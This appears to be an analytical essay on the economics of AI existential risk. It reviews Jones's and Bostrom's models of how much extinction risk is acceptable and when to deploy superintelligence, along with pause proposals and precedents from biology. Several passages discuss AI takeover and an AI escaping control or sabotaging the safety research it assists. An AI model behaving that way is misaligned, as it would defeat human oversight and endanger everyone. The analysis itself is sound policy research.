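Curvature matters so much because it determines whether utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, the average American already has 6 units of utility out of a possible 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so an AI that brought infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing. It is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility at extreme levels of wealth, but it doesn't show whether γ should be 1.5 or 3.

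The figures also describe an average American, and Jones points out that poorer people would be willing to accept more risk. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half as much. That person should accept even the 2 percent hazard and run the AI for about five years, at a total extinction risk of 10 percent, while the average American should refuse it altogether. They can't each choose their own level of risk, because extinction would kill them both.

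The formula fails at much lower incomes. Below about $5,700 a year, a seventh of average American consumption, utility becomes negative, which would mean that life was worse than death. Many people live on less than that and clearly don't see their lives that way. The model is therefore a poor guide to what risks the world's poorest people would accept, although they may have the most to gain from growth.

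### Why longer lives outweigh higher incomes

Jones's second version replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk at the moment society deploys the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. With AI, growth is much faster, and the death rate may fall by half, which would raise life expectancy to 200. Deployment is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is below

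1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

| Curvature | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

The arithmetic for γ = 2 shows where the difference comes from. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and the death rate m works like a further discount, because people may not live to enjoy later years. Welfare is then

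7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

Without AI, welfare comes to 325. Growth of 10 percent raises it to 342, and infinite consumption raises it only to 350. Growth of 10 percent with half the death rate raises it to 458, enough to justify a 29 percent risk of extinction. If AI halved the death rate without adding to growth, welfare would still be 438, enough to justify a 26 percent risk, so nearly all of the 29 percent comes from longer lives.

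The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra money but not of extra years of life. Medical gains can also be compared directly with the risk of extinction, because both change people's chance of dying. As Jones puts it in his 2025 slides, "each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I.", and only the total risk matters. Cutting the death rate by only a tenth, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, would double the acceptable risk of extinction to about 10 percent.

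Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because a catastrophe would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and its total welfare becomes enormous. If instead a fixed number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the population doubles, and someone who adds up everybody's wellbeing should accept a 50 percent chance of extinction.

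It would be a mistake to rely on these very high figures, because they depend on treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, and that the acceptable risk would be lower on that view. Anyone who values humanity's survival for its own sake, as well as the lives of individual people, has reason to share it.

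The model also compares only two options, deploying AI now or never. If researchers could make AI safer in the meantime, or find the same cures with less dangerous systems, deploying today's AI at a 25 percent risk could be a terrible choice, even though that risk is below the 29 percent limit. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further. The post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends the model to pauses. Its original code found only local optima and was corrected in August 2025. With the new code, a pause was the best choice under some assumptions. Nick Bostrom's timing model addresses the choice of when to deploy.

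### Paying to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later assumed that companies would develop AI and asked how much safety was worth. The paper began with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP because of a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

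His main example assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction ten years from now. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations. These results count only people who are already alive. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level of spending in the main example to 29.5 percent of GDP.

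In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. At a risk of 0.1 percent, with the other assumptions unchanged, no spending is worthwhile.

The effect of spending is the weakest input, since nobody knows how much a billion dollars of safety research would reduce the risk. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Jones's average would be more than three times that, and a small research field could hardly use so much money well. But society can also give up output for safety, as it did during the pandemic. A slowdown that cost 1 percent of GDP a year would be well within the range Jones considers reasonable, if it removed enough of the risk.

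### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

In Jones's model, faster growth makes a given risk easier to justify. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reached a different conclusion with a model in which society learns about the dangers over time and chooses how many sectors of the economy adopt the technology. They found that adoption should start slowly and speed up later, and that a faster-growing technology may call for slower adoption if its potential damage grows with its productivity. In the published version, this second result also requires the damage to be large.

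A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that AI would produce $10 billion of benefits in an industry this year, and that by next year everyone will know whether it is dangerous. There is a 20 percent chance that it is. If it is dangerous and the industry already depends on it, the damage will be four times the benefits AI would produce next year. With growth of 10 percent, next year's benefits are $11 billion, the damage is $44 billion and the expected damage is $8.8 billion, so adopting now is worthwhile. With growth of 50 percent, the expected damage rises to $12 billion while this year's benefits stay at $10 billion, so the industry should wait.

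This is the option value from the land example, with the harm from a mistake growing each year, and it also depends on the choice being hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that companies adopt such technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it causes. Regulating every sector the same way helps but usually doesn't fully correct this, which suggests stricter limits on AI in power grids, for example, than in advertising.

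### When faster growth lowers the risk

Jones assumes that the danger ends when society stops running the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question this, because a world that stops developing technology keeps the dangerous technologies it already has. If the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, we can find the total danger by multiplying the hazard at each level of technology by the years spent there and adding up the results.

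Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a catastrophe hazard of 1 percent a year before it reaches safety. If the stage lasts 40 years, the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent. If humanity moves twice as fast, the stage lasts 20 years and the chance is 18 percent. If humanity stops partway and remains in the stage for 200 years, the chance is 86 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk could therefore rise as technology advances and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have done, and faster growth would make the safer period arrive sooner.

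They note that this argument works only if technology eventually becomes safe and protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and humanity's chance of long-term survival falls to zero.

The argument also works less well if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new frontier model carries a 2 percent chance of escaping control, releasing ten models carries the same total risk whether it takes two years or twenty. Stopping before the tenth model would lower that risk, and so would going slower if researchers used the time to make the later models safer. Loss of control seems closer to this kind of danger, while misuse of models people have already downloaded is closer to the kind that persists after development stops. That makes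 Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument more useful against an indefinite halt on all technology than against a slowdown at the AI frontier.

Another problem is that countries may build dangerous technology for fear of falling behind, however rich they are, as one commenter objected in a forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. AI companies have given the same reason for not slowing down alone. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may easily be high, but this does not rule out growth that is too fast.

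### How likely is a catastrophe?

Estimates of the risk vary widely, partly because they refer to different events and periods. A 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites, found median estimates of existential risk of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Forecasters with good records on ordinary questions gave a lower median estimate in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, about a 0.4 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but they gave it before ChatGPT was released.

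Some people close to the leading companies give much higher figures. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 10 percent without proper safeguards, though he called current risks low. Ali (2026) gives his estimate as greater than 10 percent. Security experts responded that the incidents so far justify tighter oversight rather than panic, according to Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

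Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, is more worried about the near future. Speaking as a private citizen in a November interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) within the same year if nobody slowed down.

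An AI takeover would not necessarily cause extinction. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but some might survive. A permanent takeover would still be an existential catastrophe.

Hubinger's 10 percent, spread evenly over a decade, is a hazard of about 1 percent a year, which happens to match Jones's invented figure. Christiano's estimate is a hazard of about 10 percent a year. At that rate, if a takeover were as bad as extinction, growth would have to exceed 60 percent a year to justify switching the AI on under Jones's rule. If a takeover were half as bad, growth would have to exceed 30 percent.

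In the second version of the model, with γ = 2 and no medical gains, the limit is 4.9 percent. The forecasters' estimate is far below that, the lower survey median is almost equal to it, and Hubinger's estimate is about twice as high. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29 percent and all of these estimates are below it, although Christiano's covers only the first year. Two people who agree about the danger could therefore disagree about deployment if only one of them expects AI to double the human lifespan and thinks that nothing safer would do it.

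### How much growth has AI produced?

Jones chose a deliberately generous growth rate for AI, 10 percent a year. The United States has averaged about 2 percent for 150 years. Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the data-centre boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Investment above the earlier trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that paid for imported equipment, which doesn't add to American output. Including the effect of the accompanying boom in share prices raises the estimate to about 0.6 percent.

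These figures can't be compared directly with Jones's 10 percent. They measure how much higher GDP is after two years, not how much faster it grows each year. They also measure the effect of spending on AI, whereas Jones's growth comes from what AI lets people produce. Furman left productivity gains out of the estimate and described the evidence for them as "debatable and not large".

Other evidence on productivity is similar. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found small effects from AI so far and attributed the recent improvement in productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that productivity, adjusted for how hard people and machines are worked, rose by only 0.07 percent in the year to the first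 quarter of 2026.

According to the Chinese news report *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Furman's preferred forecast is that productivity growth will rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. If AI raised growth in Jones's second model by the same one percentage point, from 2 to 3 percent, and had no effect on death rates, the acceptable risk of extinction would fall from 4.9 to 1.5 percent at γ = 2. With logarithmic utility, it would fall from about 36 to 7 percent.

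It would be unfair, however, to settle the matter by combining Furman's growth with Christiano's risk, because Christiano is worried about superintelligence, which could presumably speed up growth far more than present systems have. Jones makes the same point more generally when he says that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away should lower both g and δ. The stopping rule depends on their ratio, and small gains from today's models are weak evidence about what that ratio is.

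They are more informative about the cost of a short delay. Furman thinks that businesses use only a small part of what existing models can do, so productivity could keep rising for some time even if the models stopped improving. A pause might also end the investment boom. In the Federal Reserve's model, losing both the data-centre boom and the gains in AI shares would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession.

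Jones's value of life can be used to estimate how much a delay must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. Suppose a one-year delay pushes all of AI's future benefits back by a year. If AI would have added one percentage point to growth, people lose about 1 percent of their consumption in every later year. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.17 percentage points. If AI would have raised growth from 2 to 10 percent, the delay has to lower the chance by about 1.3 points. If AI could also halve the death rate, another 0.5 percent of the population would die during the year of waiting, which adds roughly half a point to both figures. With growth like Furman's forecast, most of the loss from waiting would then be in lives rather than income.

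## Bostrom's model: how long people alive today should wait

If AI could cure most diseases, each year of delay would mean more people dying before the cures arrived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to work out how much delay is still worthwhile. His earlier work introduced many people to the dangers of superintelligence, so it was a surprise when he argued that people alive today might do best to build it fairly soon.

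### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. He prefers this to other writers' comparison with Russian roulette, which anyone can survive by not playing. Without an operation, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, and those risks add up. An operation carries a much larger immediate risk but may bring many years of better health. The patient can also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but may die before the operation.

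The disease in this comparison stands for the ordinary causes of death, which kill about 170,000 people a day. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing if it went well.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everybody who might live in the future. The two views differ most about extinction. Both count the deaths of about eight billion people, but the impersonal view also counts the loss of every later generation. Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

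### Now or never

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

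(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The limit is this high because the potential gain in life expectancy is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent. In Jones's model, too, the acceptable risk was far higher for longer lives than for higher incomes. Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97 percent risk, because launching later, when the risk may be lower, is also an option. Similarly, a patient told that an operation was 90 percent fatal would ask whether it might be safer next year.

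### When to stop waiting

Let p be the present risk of catastrophe, f the amount by which another year of safety research would reduce it, and d the share of people who would die of other causes during that year. Someone alive today who wants to reach the long life afterwards has a chance of 1 − p if the launch happens now. If it happens in a year, the chance is (1 − d) × (1 − p + f), because the person must survive both the year and the launch. Waiting is better if

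f > d × (1 − p + f)

The right-hand side is slightly less than d, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway. As a rule of thumb, people should wait another year as long as the risk of catastrophe falls by more than the share of people who would die in that year.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year, while 0.8 percent of people die each year.

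| Year of waiting | Risk at the start of the year | Fall in risk during the year (f) | Loss from deaths, d × (1 − p + f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20.0 percent | 2.00 points | 0.66 points |
| 5th | 13.1 percent | 1.31 points | 0.71 points |
| 9th | 8.6 percent | 0.86 points | 0.74 points |
| 10th | 7.7 percent | 0.77 points | 0.74 points |
| 11th | 7.0 percent | 0.70 points | 0.75 points |

The tenth year is the last one worth waiting for, though only just, so the best wait is ten years. (The rule of thumb alone gives nine years.) By then about 8 percent of the people alive at the start have died, and the launch still carries a 7 percent risk. Even so, the average person's chance of reaching the new era has risen from 80 to 86 percent.

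Bostrom's full formula also gives some value to the ordinary years people live while they wait. The best wait, in years, is

t = (1 / r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

where p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. For a 20 percent risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, Bostrom gets a wait of only eight months.

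Nearly all of the difference between eight months and ten years comes from the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5 percent a year, the constant rate that would leave people an average of 40 years to live. But real death rates are low for the young and climb steeply with age. At 170,000 deaths a day, the world loses a little under 0.8 percent of its population each year. That rate is better for estimating deaths during a short delay, although the rate among people already alive would rise as they aged. With 0.8 percent in place of 2.5, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about eleven years. His published waits therefore seem too short, at least where the best delay is measured in years.

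### What moves the date

The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for many combinations of initial risk and safety progress, all at the 2.5 percent death rate.

| Yearly reduction in risk | 20 percent initial risk | 50 percent | 80 percent | 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch |
| 1 percent | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
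| 10 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If research hardly reduces the risk, people die during the delay while the launch becomes only slightly safer, and if research reduces the risk quickly, a short wait is enough. The best wait is longest when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

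Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The waits below are for a risk that shrinks by 10 percent a year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 20 percent initial risk | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount the future by 3 percent a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
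| Life after the launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a launch might add more than the value of the next few decades, which a catastrophe would take away. A better life after the launch shortens the best wait, but only up to a point. With 3 percent discounting and 10 percent yearly progress, an immediate launch is never best if the risk is above about 34 percent, however good that life would be, because waiting improves the odds of reaching it.

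Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Including this risk aversion in the model lengthens the waits, but the risks that people would still take are surprisingly high. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the best time to launch under the assumptions in the last row is when the risk is still about 21 percent.

Bostrom acknowledges that he chose the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, and critics objected to the number. In the eight-month case, raising it to a million years would shorten the best wait only to about five months. Lowering it matters much more, because if a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, the formula would put the best wait at about eleven years. The case for hurrying therefore depends on superintelligence nearly abolishing death from ageing.

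Many policymakers give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a safer one. He gives no figures for the size of this effect. On another view, a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, so the young have the most to lose from an early launch and the best date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old age would no longer mean illness and decline, and partly because old people disagree with it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

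### Build quickly, then pause

So far the model has assumed that superintelligence is ready to launch. Bostrom next separates the time needed to build it from any deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help.

In the version he calculates, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 percent for the year after that. The rate then falls to 5 or 10 percent for five years, and finally to 2 percent. If the system already existed and carried a 20 percent risk, the best pause would last through the first two stages, or 1.3 years, and would cut the risk to about 10 percent.

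Suppose instead that the system is five years away and that research reduces the risk by only 5 percent a year until then. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best plan is to get the system at once and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the initial risk is 80 percent, the best plan is to take the full five years to build the system and then pause for another 2.2 years.

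The advice to hurry depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than infers from data. Without that burst, hurrying would be a mistake in the 20 percent case if the risk shrank by 5 percent a year. Waiting the first year would lower the risk from 20 to 19 percent, which outweighs the 0.8 percent of people who would die in that time.

The model also assumes that all the risk of catastrophe comes at launch, so a finished system is harmless while researchers study it. In practice someone might steal the system, or it might escape or sabotage the research it was helping with. If a finished system is dangerous even before launch, building it early and then pausing looks much less attractive.

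Timing the pause would also be hard. Jack Clark of Anthropic, in his newsletter *Import AI 445* (2026), suggests that critics might compare the strategy to catching a falling knife, where grabbing too early causes injury and grabbing too late fails to prevent the damage. Competition adds to the difficulty. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would lose its lead well before the pause ended. The pause he thinks most valuable would therefore require rivals to cooperate.

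In his model of safety testing, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the finished system is and starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by a fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures.

In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. People are better off in both cases because the test results allow an earlier launch when a system is probably safe and a later one when it probably isn't. This is another example of option value, which Bostrom says exists only if the people in charge are willing to let bad results delay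 a launch.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took the impersonal view and came close to the opposite conclusion. It began with the enormous number of people who could live if humanity spread through space. Any delay in developing the technology means that fewer of them will live. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a century loses only a tiny fraction of that future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since one percent of even one billion years is 10 million.

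The best time to wait depends heavily on whether we count only people alive today or humanity's whole future. If that future would last a billion years, a year of delay loses a billionth of it, whereas people alive today lose 0.8 percent a year to ordinary deaths. For a risk that starts at 20 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year, counting the whole future raises the best wait from ten years to about 160.

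Other threats to humanity's survival would shorten the best wait. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of deploying superintelligence against dangers it might protect people from, such as engineered pandemics. If those other dangers carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove them, the best wait in the example would be 29 years, with a risk at launch of just under 1 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and worried that it would be rational for selfish people to accept even more risk.

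The impersonal view also has extreme implications. In a 2013 paper Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, which implies at least 10 million billion future people. A government that took this literally could justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in risk that no one could prove.

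Few people hold either view in its pure form. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter reran the model for people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent risk and 10 percent yearly progress, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years, and those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. If they would give up half, every case in Bostrom's main table had a wait of at least 28 years or no launch at all. This is probably the most damaging result for the argument that existing people should hurry, because it depends on only modest concern for later generations.

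Oliver Habryka objected in the same discussion that the person-affecting view is too implausible to guide such a decision. He argued that earlier generations, had they followed it, would have had to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally. He also said that working out what one moral view implies is a normal part of philosophy, and that the person-affecting view might be one component of a more plausible mixture.

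Habryka accepted that governments don't give future people equal weight, but pointed out that this is very different from not caring about extinction as long as everyone alive is happy. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people don't see extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it directly. This is reasonable evidence that the impersonal view doesn't describe what people want. It doesn't show that the pure person-affecting view does, since people can care much less about future generations than about their own families and still be willing to wait a decade for the sake of those generations.

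### Who agreed to the operation?

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and developing superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He thinks that if most people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they wouldn't answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent.

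Jan Kulveit, another forum critic, made a similar complaint. Bostrom replied that analysing a patient's options can be useful whoever makes the final decision. He expects that processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate will decide the outcome, so he thinks it is more useful to ask which way people should try to push the outcome.

This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand, and the model's results are a good reason to take that demand seriously. People of different ages disagree about the best date even if they agree on every fact. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within a year, so in the worked example they should want to launch immediately, while a healthy 20-year-old should want to wait about two decades. Only one launch date is possible, and averaging over the whole population doesn't settle whose interests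 should prevail.

Bostrom says that he is only exploring one perspective. Häggström also calls this statement a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown recommendations readers will take away anyway. There is some truth in this, because although the paper states its qualifications clearly and repeats them in its conclusions, the surgery comparison is much easier to remember.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

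Several forum critics asked why people should have to choose between superintelligence and dying on the usual schedule, when ordinary medical research, perhaps with the help of less powerful AI, might slow ageing first. Bostrom models this possibility. In one scenario, if the yearly death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as superintelligence was ready, the best pause for a system with an 80 percent risk would grow from 6.3 to 18 years. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3, it would be nearly 34 years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and his main results assume that it doesn't happen.

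One commenter proposed cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it worked, deaths during a delay would not be permanent, and a failed attempt would harm nobody else. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer wait. He thought there was a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but noted that hardly anyone uses them and anti-ageing research has been slow.

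The critics have the stronger argument. A government that wanted fewer people to die while waiting for advanced AI could fund ageing research without risking extinction, though nobody knows whether the research will succeed. Even partial success would help, because any fall in the death rate justifies a longer wait.

Another objection is that some outcomes could be worse than death, to which Bostrom assigns a value of zero. A few people in control of superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and if that is worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence that escaped human control might not kill everyone. The acceptable chance of losing control could therefore be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction, though only for someone who minds losing control less than dying.

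### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom calculates his waiting times as if somebody could choose the launch date. He warns that in practice a badly planned pause could do more harm than good. One that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to stop later, when stopping would help more. Careless rules could create a lot of paperwork for researchers without reducing the danger. If the pause covered only some countries or companies, the work could move to less scrupulous developers, and an exemption for national security could move it into secret military programmes.

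A pause that everyone obeyed could also go wrong. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, ending it might cause an overhang, a sudden jump in capabilities. The world would also remain exposed to dangers that better AI might have reduced. Enforcement might require intrusive surveillance, and the pause could become permanent if each new group of decision-makers found its own reasons to delay the launch.

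These risks depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use up its lead, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but brings more danger of bureaucracy and militarisation. An international ban might prevent a military race if inspectors could verify it, but it would carry a greater risk of never ending. He also mentions a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

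Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these failures are, so his list shows what a good pause would have to avoid but not whether a particular proposal is worth trying. Many of the same failures could also happen during the late pause he prefers. Rivals could still cheat, and governments would be most tempted to exempt themselves once a working superintelligence was within reach.

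## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

Bostrom would save the main pause until superintelligence existed and researchers could study it. The best-known call for an earlier pause is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published it in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

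### What the signatories wanted

The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. They said governments should impose it if the companies couldn't arrange it quickly, and that work on existing models could continue.

During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers introduce seven measures, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of compute, and liability for harm caused by AI.

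More than 2,000 people signed within days, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The early signatories included the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody knew what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". This was a serious flaw because outsiders were meant to be able to verify the pause. OpenAI hadn't published how much compute it had used to train GPT-4, so a rival couldn't have told whether its own next model was over the limit.

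No company paused. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023), but it didn't require them to stop anything.

### How biologists stopped in 1974

The signatories argued that society had paused dangerous technologies before, citing human cloning and some virus research. A closer precedent is the moratorium on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genes from different organisms.

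By 1973 biologists could insert such DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group acknowledged that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

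Many scientists protested, but everybody complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Seven months later about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and decided, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued those rules in July 1976. The rules required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. Some experiments had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

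The feared diseases never appeared. In *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), two of Asilomar's organisers reported that scientists had done millions of experiments without documented harm to public health, and that most such work no longer needed regulation. The moratorium therefore probably prevented no disaster, but that doesn't make it a mistake, since nobody knew this in 1974 and the delay was short. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) thought the main achievement was winning the public's trust. Congress considered several bills to restrict the research but passed none.

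Biologists learned that the work was safe mostly by doing it under the new rules, not by waiting. The moratorium gave them time to decide how to run the experiments safely even if the fears were justified.

### The virus experiments of 2014 to 2017

The second precedent went less smoothly. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but didn't spread from person to person. In January 2012 the researchers and their colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

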